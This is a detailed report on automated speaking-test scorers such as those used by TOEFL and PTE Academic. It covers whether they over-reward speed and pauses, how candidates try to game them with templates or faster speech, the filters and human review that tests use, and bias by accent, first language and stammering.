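| Phrases with the wrong pitch pattern | Listeners' average rating (1 to 5) | UTMOS, one of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 |
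| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 |

None of the other models changed by more than about 0.1 points either. This is scorer C's pattern, but much more extreme. Takagi and colleagues had also included clips with noise and distortion, so they could rule out that the models respond to nothing. Mild distortion lowered the listeners' average from 3.49 to 1.73 and UTMOS's from 3.35 to 1.90. A test of a speaking scorer should also include an edit that ought to lower any reasonable score, such as replacing half of the answer with nonsense.

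The study shows that software can match people's judgments well on one kind of fault and miss another completely. The models had little or no Japanese speech in their training data, though, so models trained on Japanese might do better.

Takagi and colleagues also changed the speed of clips, from half to twice the original. Listeners preferred a middle speed, as in Munro and Derwing's experiment, but the models' scores didn't follow a similar pattern. A correlation between speed and ratings would have hidden this, since ratings that rise and then fall as speed increases can produce a correlation close to zero.

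### When examiners are a poor yardstick

Comparing a scorer with examiners shows whether it relies on a feature more than they do, but not whether the examiners are right. If they give too much credit for speaking rate, a scorer trained on their marks can do the same without the comparison revealing it.

Examiners may also respond to speech differently when they are rating it than when they are just listening. *Task-dependent consequences of disfluency in perception of native and non-native speech* points out that earlier experiments each studied pauses with a single listening task. The same pause might lower a fluency rating without affecting how well a listener understands the speaker, or it might even help by giving the listener time to think.

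A better measure for a test of communication is whether listeners can use what they hear. For example, they could choose the picture a speaker is describing, or answer questions about a lecture the speaker has summarised. One group would hear the original and another the version with shorter pauses. If both groups did equally well, a much higher score for the edited version would be hard to justify. Hahn's experiment on sentence stress used this kind of measure, testing how much students remembered of a talk.

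An easy task could miss a real difference between two versions, because most listeners would get everything right in both. Measuring how quickly they respond can help, as it did in Slowiaczek's experiment on shifted stress.

Universities may care more about how students cope after admission. Editing recordings can't test this directly, because both versions of a recording come from the same student, who has only one set of later results. Researchers would have to estimate how well pausing in the test predicts later performance among otherwise similar students, then compare that with how much pausing affects the test scores. Suppose students who differ by one standard deviation in pausing, but are alike in vocabulary, grammar and content, typically differ by 0.05 standard deviations in seminar work and 0.30 in test scores. Pausing would then influence the scores too much for predicting how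 students cope after admission.

This evidence would also have weaknesses. Universities have later results only for the students they admitted, and grades depend on much besides speaking. Pauses could also affect teachers' ratings of seminar work, like those in Isbell and Crowther's study. Success at a listening task is probably the best single criterion for deciding how much credit short pauses deserve, because researchers can combine it with editing and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker.

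### Who could run the test

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on a speaking test in current use, because a company could have done so without publishing the results. Neither Gao and colleagues' study of the Cambridge scorers nor Cai and colleagues' account of Duolingo's includes the full experiment.

Test companies can run this experiment because they have large numbers of real answers, trained examiners and unlimited use of the live scorer on any file. An outsider would have to play edited recordings into a microphone under exam conditions, which a company would reasonably treat as cheating, and would get back only a score that combines many answers. If halving the pauses raised each of the four TOEFL interview answers by 0.2 points, the raw total would rise by only 0.8 out of 55, and the reported score might not change.

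Researchers without a company's help can still train their own scorers and test them on edited answers from collections such as the Speak & Improve Corpus. This could show whether a type of network tends to rely too much on pauses, but a scorer used in a real test might behave differently if it was trained on different data. General-purpose speech language models are easier to test because anyone with access can send them edited recordings.

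Universities could press test companies for more openness. Martin (2026), in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, reports that speakers at a Pearson admissions summit in November 2026 said universities should expect openness about how a test's AI works. Edited-audio tests would provide useful information about this without revealing trade secrets. An independent laboratory could send a company several thousand recordings, with edited and unedited versions mixed together, and receive a score for each one without needing the scorer's weights or training data.

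## Can candidates raise their scores without speaking better?

Researchers can make a speaker sound faster by editing a recording. Candidates can do something similar by hurrying, filling silences or reciting sentences they learned at home. Preparation is a concern when it raises the score more than it raises ability, but a learner who practises until words come more easily really has improved.

### Why a good predictor can fail

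A measurement that predicts ability well may predict it badly once people try to influence it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. How much less accurate the measurement becomes depends on who changes their behaviour.

Suppose a scorer uses only speaking rate, which correlates with ability at 0.60 among ordinary candidates, and 16% of them pass. A course then teaches people to speak one standard deviation faster without improving their English. If rate and ability follow bell curves, the results are:

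| Who takes the course | Correlation between rate and ability | Candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 16% |
| Everybody | 0.60 | 50% |
| A random half | 0.54 | 33% |
| The weaker half | 0.23 | 28% |

If everybody takes the course, the pass rate triples but the correlation doesn't change, because the candidates stay in the same order. A company that monitored only correlations would miss the problem. It might notice the higher average score, but better teaching could also explain that.

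If only the weaker half take the course, fewer people pass than in the other two coached groups, but the share of passing candidates with below-average ability rises from 14% before the course to 52% afterwards.

### What candidates say they do

Handley and Wang mention reports that learners speak to automated scorers as quickly as possible without attending to meaning, but the figures in the survey they cite support a weaker claim. The survey is Xi, Schmidgall and Wang (2016), *Chinese Users’ Perceptions of the Use of Automated Scoring*, a chapter in *Assessing Chinese Learners of English*, edited by Yu and Jin (2016).

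The 227 respondents had taken an online TOEFL practice test whose spoken answers were scored by SpeechRater. Nearly a quarter hadn't known that software did the scoring. Only 34 said they had changed how they answered because of it, and they could report more than one change:

- 23 tried hard to pronounce words carefully
- 19 tried to keep speaking even if they made little sense
- 16 spoke as quickly as they could
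- 14 tried to organise their speech carefully

About 7% of all respondents said they had hurried, and 8% said they had kept talking whether or not they made sense. The researchers didn't record which tactics people combined, so we can't tell how many did both. Careful pronunciation and organisation are also what a good teacher would recommend.

These figures probably understate what happens in a real exam, because a higher score on a practice test has little value. Some interviewees said they had answered normally because they wanted useful practice or because they didn't want to waste an expensive test. Three said they didn't know how to answer any other way.

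The researchers also asked whether people would try to trick the software if the score affected important decisions. The table gives the share who were at least somewhat likely to try.

| Who would score the important test | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with software as a check | 51% | 24% |
| Software alone | 57% | 68% |

The interviews involved only 35 people, but the interviewers explained the difference between scoring by software alone and scoring that included a human, which many survey respondents had misunderstood. Once people understood this, having a human scorer made a large difference to what they said they would do. One reason people gave for trying to trick software that scored alone was that it would be unfair to hold back if others did it.

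Zhang (2019) surveyed 260 students before the spoken English part of a university entrance exam in China. Most admitted reciting expressions and templates that their teachers believed would earn high automated scores, whatever the task was about.

Coaching companies encourage similar beliefs. Magoosh's guide to the 2026 test, *Free TOEFL Speaking Practice*, tells candidates that "delivery is what the AI actually measures". It recommends practising pronunciation, rhythm and pacing over memorising impressive vocabulary. Practising clear speech is a legitimate way to prepare. The claim about delivery is roughly right for sentence repetition, where the test supplies the words, but too strong for the interview, where ETS's software also measures vocabulary, grammar and organisation.

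### Do the tactics work?

None of this shows that the tactics raise scores. Yu and colleagues (2017) came closer by surveying about 1,500 Chinese TOEFL candidates about how they had prepared for the speaking section. Taking practice tests on ETS's website was the only activity that significantly predicted their scores. The practice may have improved their English or taught them what the software rewards. It may also have made them familiar with the format, which can make a score more accurate if nerves would otherwise have made it too low. Another possibility is that more capable and determined candidates practised more.

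A coaching experiment could separate these explanations if it measured speaking ability outside the test. Researchers would randomly assign learners to lessons in test tactics or ordinary speaking lessons. Before and after the lessons, everyone would take the automated test and describe pictures to listeners, who would try to identify each picture. Suppose the tactics group gained 0.5 standard deviations on the test and 0.1 on the picture task, while the other group gained 0.3 on both. The tactics would then have raised learners' scores much more than their communication improved. Neither Yu and colleagues' survey nor Xi, Schmidgall and Wang's included such an outside measure.

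Speaking too fast could also lower a candidate's score. Hurried speech is harder for the software to recognise, and a misrecognised word can lower the measures of grammar and vocabulary. The scorer that Bamdev and colleagues examined gave almost no extra credit for speed above about 2.4 words per second.

The clearest evidence that people can fool an automated scorer comes from essays. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writers tried to fool e-rater, ETS's essay scorer. The essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times came from this study. According to Xi, Schmidgall and Wang, people with more expertise were more likely to get a higher score from e-rater than from human raters.

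A later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that ETS responded by adding flags for such essays. But Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that produced incoherent essays containing the features that automated scorers count, and several scoring systems rated them highly. In 2018, ETS researchers reported a way to detect that program's essays too. Both fixes addressed weaknesses that people had already found. These systems are old and scored writing, so today's speech scorers may not have the same faults, but a filter for one known tactic can still miss a new one.

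### Filters

Speech scorers have filters as well. The system in Zechner, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Automated Scoring of Speaking Tasks in the Test of English-for-Teaching (TEFT)*, built at ETS for an exam for English teachers, includes models that flag answers the software can't properly score. Such a filter might look for several different problems:

- Silence, heavy noise or another language is usually the easiest to detect, because the sound or the recogniser's confidence gives it away.
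- To find an off-topic answer, software can compare its words with the question and with other people's answers.
- To find a memorised answer, software can compare it with known texts and with answers from other candidates. If the candidate has inserted words from the question, an off-topic filter may miss it.

A filter's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are memorised, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the genuine ones. It flags 900 memorised answers and 1,980 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged answers are genuine. Giving every flagged answer a zero would be indefensible, but it would be reasonable to have people review them, since they would listen to 2,880 answers instead of 100,000.

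Even a good detection rate applies only to the kinds of answer in the test data. Candidates adapt, and coaches can stop using a text once testers recognize it.

### PTE Academic brings people back for content

Pearson has changed PTE Academic mainly to deal with templated answers, which consist largely of memorised sentences that fit almost any question, with a few words from the current question inserted. According to TOEFL Resources, which reported on a Pearson webinar, people previously scored only answers that the software flagged as anomalous. Under the new arrangement it described, a person would check the content of every answer in two tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture.

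Pearson (2025) then announced that it would add two speaking tasks on 7 August 2025, responding to a situation and summarising a group discussion. It said software and human experts would work together to detect copied or unoriginal answers, but didn't say how many such answers they catch or how often they wrongly suspect a genuine one.

Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a guide for candidates, explains how the test is marked. Software scores every answer. In seven of the 22 task types, a person also scores the content on the same scale as the software, and if the two scores differ, a second person decides. Four of the seven are speaking tasks: describing an image, retelling a lecture, and the two new tasks. Markers don't see the candidate's name or photograph, and different people usually mark different answers from the same test.

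Pearson still calls the test primarily AI-scored, with human review a small part of the process. However, human judgment overrides the software's when the two disagree on the content of these longer answers. Reading aloud and sentence repetition aren't on the list, but human marking of content would add little there because the software already has the expected words.

According to the same guide, people will never score pronunciation or oral fluency. Pearson says this to reassure candidates that no marker will judge their accent. It also means that nobody decides whether a candidate sounds smooth because they speak English well or because they are reciting.

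### TOEFL has moved the other way

Until August 2019, two people rated each TOEFL speaking answer. SpeechRater then replaced one of them, and TOEFL Resources noted that ETS hadn't explained how it combined the two scores.

The revised test of 21 January 2026 relies more on software. ETS's AI engine scores the spoken answers, and people step in when it has difficulty. ETS says it also uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine. Manna and colleagues say people regularly review a random sample to check quality and help update the models. TOEFL Resources quotes another ETS document, apparently about the TOEFL, in which AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample.

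Most likely, software now scores every answer and people score only some. ETS hasn't said how many answers people score, and Ren and Blackhurst also conclude that the extent of human involvement is unclear.

| Part of the score | PTE Academic since August 2025 | TOEFL from August 2019 | Revised TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of longer answers | Software and a person, with a second person if they differ | A person, as part of an overall judgement | Software, with a person for some answers |
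| Fluency and pronunciation in those answers | Software only | SpeechRater, alongside the person's overall judgement | Software, with a person for some answers |
| Repeating sentences | Software | Not in the test | Software, with a person for some answers |

Human review of uncertain cases works best for answers that the software detects as unusual. A well-rehearsed template may look ordinary, with clear speech, correct grammar and plenty of connectives, so the software could give it the wrong score with high confidence. Random review is as likely to select a template as any other answer, but it covers few people. If ETS reviewed a hypothetical 5% of answers, there would be a 19% chance that a person heard at least one of a candidate's four interview answers.

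The revised TOEFL's tasks also give some protection against memorised answers. Candidates can't memorise answers for sentence repetition, which supplies most of the raw points, unless they know the sentences in advance. The interview gives no preparation time, which makes it harder to fit a memorised answer to the question, though candidates can still memorise openings and all-purpose reasons. Ren and Blackhurst worry that candidates will practise short routines for these formats instead of developing skills they need at university. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence from people who have taken the new test.

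Candidates' beliefs about the scoring also matter. Pearson tells them that a person will mark the content of their longer answers. Magoosh tells TOEFL candidates that they don't need to impress a human with their ideas. Judging by the interviews about the practice test, Pearson's message should discourage tricks, while Magoosh's may encourage them even if ETS's checks work well.

### What a fluency score means for a prepared answer

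Human marking should catch most answers that have little to do with the question, but it doesn't make the remaining marks mean what they would in a spontaneous answer. Suppose a task gives up to 5 marks each for content, pronunciation and fluency, and adds them up. The marks below are invented.

| Answer | Content | Pronunciation | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited template, content scored by software that it fools | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
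| The same template, content scored by a person | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Relevant but hesitant answer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Human marking removes the template's advantage, but a template answer still scores as well as one that responds to the question. A test could also withhold the other marks when the content is very poor. That would deal with answers that are almost entirely template, but many prepared answers are only partly template.

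Pace and pauses are evidence of ability only if the speaker is finding words and building sentences while talking. Someone reciting has already done that work, perhaps with a teacher's help. If a candidate recites for the first 15 seconds of a 40-second answer at 4 syllables per second, then speaks freely for the other 25 seconds at 2.4, the speech rate for the whole answer is 3.0, which is 25% higher than the candidate's unscripted rate. Even if the unscripted part deserved good marks for content, the fluency score would be too high.

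It's hard to say how much memorised language is too much. Fluent speakers use many ready-made phrases, and a learner who has memorised "it depends on what you mean by" has learned some useful English. A phrase that helps someone express their own point deserves credit, but a paragraph they would have recited whatever the question gives little evidence of how well they speak.

If a detector can identify the recited part of an answer with confidence, the software could measure fluency only on the rest, if enough remains. Alternatively, people could judge whether an answer sounds spontaneous without scoring the speaker's accent. Pearson's rule against human scoring of fluency needn't prevent this, because the marker would decide only whether the fluency measure applies to the answer, and the software would still produce the score. A live examiner can also ask an unexpected follow-up question,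 which isn't possible in a test with a fixed set of recorded questions.

None of these measures would deal with a candidate who answers the question in their own words but deliberately speaks faster. The content is genuine, so a content marker would have no reason to lower the score. Unless the faster delivery makes the answer easier to follow, the candidate has gained marks for speed alone.

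## Are some groups of speakers scored too low because of how they sound?

A candidate can learn to speak faster for a test, but can't easily lose an accent or a stammer. If either lowers a score without making the person worse at communicating in English, the error affects the same people every time they take the test. A gap between groups' average scores could be a sign of this error, but isn't enough to prove it.

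### Unequal averages

Scores differ a good deal between groups of speakers even when people do all the scoring. Labroo and colleagues report examiners' average scores for 1,657 people who took the speaking part of BULATS, a business English test scored from 0 to 6.

| Group | Average score | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 4.46 | 3.64 |
| Polish speakers | 4.00 | 3.67 |
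| Thai speakers | 3.38 | 3.73 |
| Gujarati speakers | 3.31 | 3.76 |
| Aged 30 or under | 3.63 | 3.80 |
| Women | 3.69 | 3.69 (men) |

Dutch is closely related to English, and people in the Netherlands hear English often. Software that gave Dutch and Gujarati speakers the same average would probably score at least one group wrongly. Test takers are also rarely typical of everyone who speaks their language. If Dutch firms tested only staff who already dealt with foreign clients, the Dutch average would be high for that reason alone.

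Equal average scores don't show whether a test is biased either. If the women in this sample spoke better English than the men, equal averages would mean the test was biased against women.

### Comparing people of equal ability

A better test is whether the software agrees with examiners equally well for every group. For each group, the standardised difference is:

d = (average software score − average examiner score) ÷ standard deviation of examiners' scores

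Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 points. Group A averages 3.6 from both the software and the examiners, so its d is 0. Group B averages 3.2 from the examiners and 3.0 from the software, so its d is −0.2 ÷ 0.8 = −0.25. The gap between the groups is 0.4 points in the examiners' scores and 0.6 in the software's, and only the extra 0.2 points is evidence that the software scores Group B too low.

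If both groups had a d of −0.25, the software would be equally strict with both, and the company could fix that by adding 0.2 points to every score. Bias between groups shows up as different values of d. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to score TOEFL essays. The model was more lenient than human raters towards all four language groups tested, and most lenient towards German speakers. It received only text, so scores can differ by first language even when accent plays no part.

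This test assumes that the examiners are fair. If they mark group B down by 0.3 points for its accent, software trained on their marks can learn to do the same, and d will then be 0 for both groups. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that raters are more lenient towards speakers who share their language background. It also cites a review that found that people's ratings of accented speech correspond poorly to how well they can transcribe it.

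To avoid relying on raters, they compared pupils with similar results in listening, reading and writing. The method sorts everyone into ability bands using those results, then subtracts one group's average speaking score from the other's within each band. The final figure weights each band by the share of the second group in it:

z = sum of (share of group B in the band × (group B's average − group A's average)) ÷ standard deviation of speaking scores

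Here is an invented example with three bands and a standard deviation of 1 point:

| Band | Share of group A | Share of group B | Group A's average | Group B's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| High | 50% | 20% | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

Overall, group B scores 0.82 points lower than group A (2.48 against 3.30), mostly because more of group B is in the low band. Within bands, the weighted difference is 0.5 × −0.1 + 0.3 × −0.3 + 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.22, so z is −0.22. Ignoring the sign, ETS and other testing organisations call a value below 0.17 weak, from 0.17 up to 0.25 moderate, and 0.25 or more strong.

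A large z is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias. Two groups that read and write English equally well may not speak it equally well, particularly if one learned it from textbooks and the other from neighbours.

### Why one scorer can pass one test and fail another

Comparing software with examiners can also make a scorer look biased when it ignores speakers' backgrounds. Suppose such a scorer correlates with examiners at 0.80. Because its evidence is imperfect, its best predictions lie closer to the overall average than the examiners' marks do. If Dutch speakers are half a standard deviation above average on the examiners' marks, the software will typically put them only 0.5 × 0.80² = 0.32 above. Their d is then 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18, which looks like bias against Dutch accents. A group half a standard deviation below average would typically have a d of +0.18, which looks like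 bias in its favor.

The company could remove these gaps by adding points to Dutch speakers' scores and subtracting points from the weaker group's. Two people who gave the same answer would then get different scores because of their first languages, which is more obviously unfair. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, studied such conflicts with simulated and real scores from an English test. They concluded that total fairness may not be achievable and that different definitions of fairness may need different solutions.

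Another option is to compare software scores only among people who got the same mark from examiners. In the Dutch example, this removes the gap, although random error in examiners' marks can create a smaller gap in the other direction. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) used a measure of this kind and two overall measures on French essays. It found no gender bias, and a small bias by language only among essays on which the raters agreed weakly. Using several measures is sensible because each can miss something the others detect.

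### Changing only the voice

Experiments can avoid having to estimate speakers' ability by keeping the words fixed and changing the speaker. For example, synthetic voices could read the same answers in several accents, and the software would score each version for delivery and content.

A content score that varies with accent is wrong, whatever the test is meant to measure, because the content is the same in every version. A delivery score might reasonably be lower when speech is hard to follow. Listeners could write down what they hear in each version to show whether this explains the lower delivery scores.

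A speech synthesiser may produce some accents less naturally than others, so the software could be responding to an odd rhythm that no real speaker has. Recordings of real speakers are a useful check, but real speakers differ in pace, voice and recording quality as well as accent. A pattern that appears in both synthesised and real speech is more convincing than one that appears in only one of them.

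Accent affects the replies of general-purpose models more on some tasks than on others. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 406 people to 12 audio models. The speakers all read the same paragraph, and each had one of six first languages. The models' tasks included suggesting hobbies for the speaker, writing a story about an imaginary person, and reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. The researchers measured how much the content of the replies differed between accents, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference).

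| Task | Average difference between accents | Models with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Writing a story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 |

The job review is the closest to scoring a test, since it covers competence and recommended pay, and it has the smallest difference. That is only mildly reassuring, because four of the models scored exactly 0 on it, which probably means they gave almost every speaker the same stock review. When Lin and colleagues repeated the work with 24 other speakers, each reading 400 sentences, 7 of the 12 models showed a clear difference in the job review. The measure doesn't show which accents the models favoured. Most of the models were fairly small, so the latest commercial ones may behave differently.

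We can't tell from these results how the TOEFL or PTE scorer treats the same accents. A dedicated scorer is trained on examiners' marks, so it may learn to ignore accent or to copy the examiners' prejudices. But Qwen2-Audio, one of the 12 models, also became a dedicated scorer in the Linguaskill experiment, when researchers trained it on marks. Such training may not remove whatever bias a model began with.

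### What is known about dedicated scorers

ETS has monitored its scoring software, SpeechRater, by group for years. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses*, show how to compare SpeechRater with human raters using charts and statistics, including for subgroups of test takers. According to Kwako and colleagues, SpeechRater's scores diverged from the raters' for several first-language groups. In work for the OECD, Baker cites this study and one by Loukina, Madnani and Zechner when he warns that software may systematically underrate learners from some countries. His warning is fair, but "diverged" could mean that scores were too high or too low, and SpeechRater has changed a lot since then.

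The most careful work comparing speakers of equal ability comes from American schools. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (*Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, 2022) tested BERT, a network pretrained on text, on one short question from an English test for pupils in grades 2 and 3. They had 9,505 answers, typically about five seconds long. Among equally proficient pupils, they found no statistically significant difference by gender or home language in either the software's scores or the raters'.

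There are reasons to be cautious about this result. More than three quarters of the answers got the top mark, which would make any bias hard to detect. The researchers also removed 642 answers for which the speech recogniser returned nothing, some of them because the child had whispered. Finally, the result for Vietnamese speakers narrowly missed the threshold for significance (*p* = 0.0025, against a required 0.0018). The researchers had allowed a false discovery rate of 2.5%; at the more usual 5%, the threshold would have been 0.0036 and the result would have been significant.

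Their 2023 study was much larger, with 15,000 pupils, ten first-language groups and three questions of different lengths for each of two age groups. Among older pupils (grades 9 to 12) with similar results in the other skills, raters' own scores differed moderately by first language (the average size of z was 0.196). The average was 0.025 higher with BERT's scores. That increase is statistically significant but tiny in practice, and the software's scores did not differ significantly from the raters' for any single language group. Gender differences were weak throughout.

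A company that only compared BERT with the raters would therefore have found almost no problem, even though both gave different scores to equally proficient speakers of different languages. Among younger children, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages scored lower than equally proficient Spanish speakers, while among older children, speakers of nearly every other language scored higher than Spanish speakers. The gaps were larger on longer questions, and for older children z was 0.184 higher on the longest question than on the shortest.

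The researchers narrowed down the cause but couldn't identify it. BERT received only transcripts, so two pupils with identical transcripts had to get the same score however they sounded. Yet removing the sound didn't reduce the gaps. Perhaps the groups really did differ in speaking ability, or perhaps raters' reactions to accents affected the marks and BERT learned to reproduce that effect from word choices that go with certain first languages.

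Transcription errors seem a less likely explanation here. The recogniser got 26% of words wrong for older Vietnamese speakers, compared with 9% for Arabic speakers, yet BERT scored the Vietnamese group much as raters did. BERT had trained on equally faulty transcripts, which may have helped. A scorer that counts each recognition error as bad grammar would give the Vietnamese group lower scores.

### Looking for groups inside a neural scorer

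Labroo and colleagues' 2026 study of BULATS examined one scorer that uses transcripts and another that uses both sound and transcripts. They looked for a direction in each network's internal numbers that separates a group, such as Dutch speakers, from everyone else. Then they measured whether moving in that direction would change the score. A value of 1 means the score stays the same, below 1 means it rises, and above 1 means it falls.

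| Direction in the network's last hidden layer | Transcript scorer | Sound and transcript scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Level B1 or above | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Dutch speaker | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati speaker | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Woman | 1.11 | 1.04 |

The transcript scorer's results follow the examiners' averages, with Dutch speakers up and Gujarati speakers down. Dutch candidates spoke better English on average, so a direction that distinguishes their transcripts may largely reflect good English, though bias is also possible. The slight effect against women is harder to attribute to English ability because women and men had the same average. But the network barely separated the two groups at that layer (52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), so I would give this figure little weight.

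The scorer that also uses sound contains far more information about the speaker. At an earlier layer, a simple classifier could identify gender with 85% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 89%. Labroo and colleagues describe its scores as nearly insensitive to all such attributes. The figures support this for gender but are less reassuring for Dutch speakers, because the value of 0.89 is almost the same as the 0.88 for being at B1 or above, which the scorer is supposed to reward.

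Many studies have too few speakers to detect bias. In Uehara's *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, the correlation between the timing formula and rated fluency ranged from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for those from Thailand. The groups had at most 20 speakers, and the 95% interval for Taiwan ran from −0.16 to 0.85, so Uehara rightly draws no conclusion. If software and examiner scores correlate at 0.80 and have the same spread, a group of 20 speakers gives d, the mean gap between the two sets of scores in standard deviations, a margin of error of about ±0.28. A margin of ±0.10 requires about 160 speakers from each group.

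### People who stammer or habitually speak slowly

People who stammer may repeat a sound, stretch it, or get stuck in silence before a word they know well. Software that measures pauses will usually count that silence as a pause. It often falls in the middle of a clause, where pauses are the best sign of trouble with the language. Other people don't stammer but articulate slowly, a habit that can carry over from their first language.

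The table shows two altered versions of the 20-second answer from the earlier worked example, both with the original words. One adds four one-second silent blocks inside clauses, and the other slows articulation by 20%.

| Measure | Original | With four blocks | Slower articulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 s | 24 s | 23.8 s |
| Speech rate (syllables per second) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
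| Mean length of run (syllables) | 12 | 6.7 | 12 |
| Silence | 25% | 38% | 21% |

Suppose a scorer used Handley and Wang's weights for predicting how well speakers got their message across. Four blocks in 60 syllables add 6.7 mid-clause pauses per 100 syllables, which would lower the score by about 0.9 points on their scale from 0 to 7. Slower articulation would lower it by about 0.7. Those weights came from learners whose pauses and speed partly reflected their English, but the same deduction would not reflect the English of someone who blocks just as often in their first language.

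Repeated sounds can lower scores further. If the recogniser mistakes part of a word for a different word, a scorer may count a grammatical error. If it keeps the repetitions, they lower any fluency measure that includes them. Only software scores fluency in PTE Academic, so no human marker would ordinarily decide whether a silence was a stammer.

It is unclear how large these effects are on a real test. Kwako and colleagues excluded pupils with disabilities, and Labroo and colleagues analysed only proficiency, first language, gender and age. Comparing first-language groups can't measure these effects either, because people who stammer are a small share of every group and hardly affect its average.

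Test providers commonly offer extra time, breaks or a separate room to candidates with a documented disability. Extra time lets slower speakers include as much content. At 3.0 syllables a second, a candidate can say 135 syllables in a 45-second TOEFL interview answer, and a speaker slowed to 2.5 needs 54 seconds to say as many. But extra time doesn't change syllables per second, the length of runs between pauses or the share of silence, so a scorer that uses those measures would still make the same deductions.

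Adjusting the scoring would address the problem more directly. A provider could leave out the fluency measures or give the recording to an examiner who knows about the stammer. But leaving out fluency discards evidence of how easily the person finds words in English, and an examiner may find it hard to tell a stammering block from a pause to search for a word. Exempting the candidate from the speaking test avoids an unfair score but leaves a university with no evidence of speaking ability.

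A recording in the candidate's first language could help the examiner distinguish their usual way of speaking from weak English. Using this baseline for ordinary candidates would encourage cheating and hold each person to a different standard. Both objections are weaker for someone with a documented stammer, since the provider already has independent evidence of it and would be removing the effect of a disability rather than excusing weak English. Slow speakers without a diagnosis would not get this help, although the timing measures can lower their scores almost as much.
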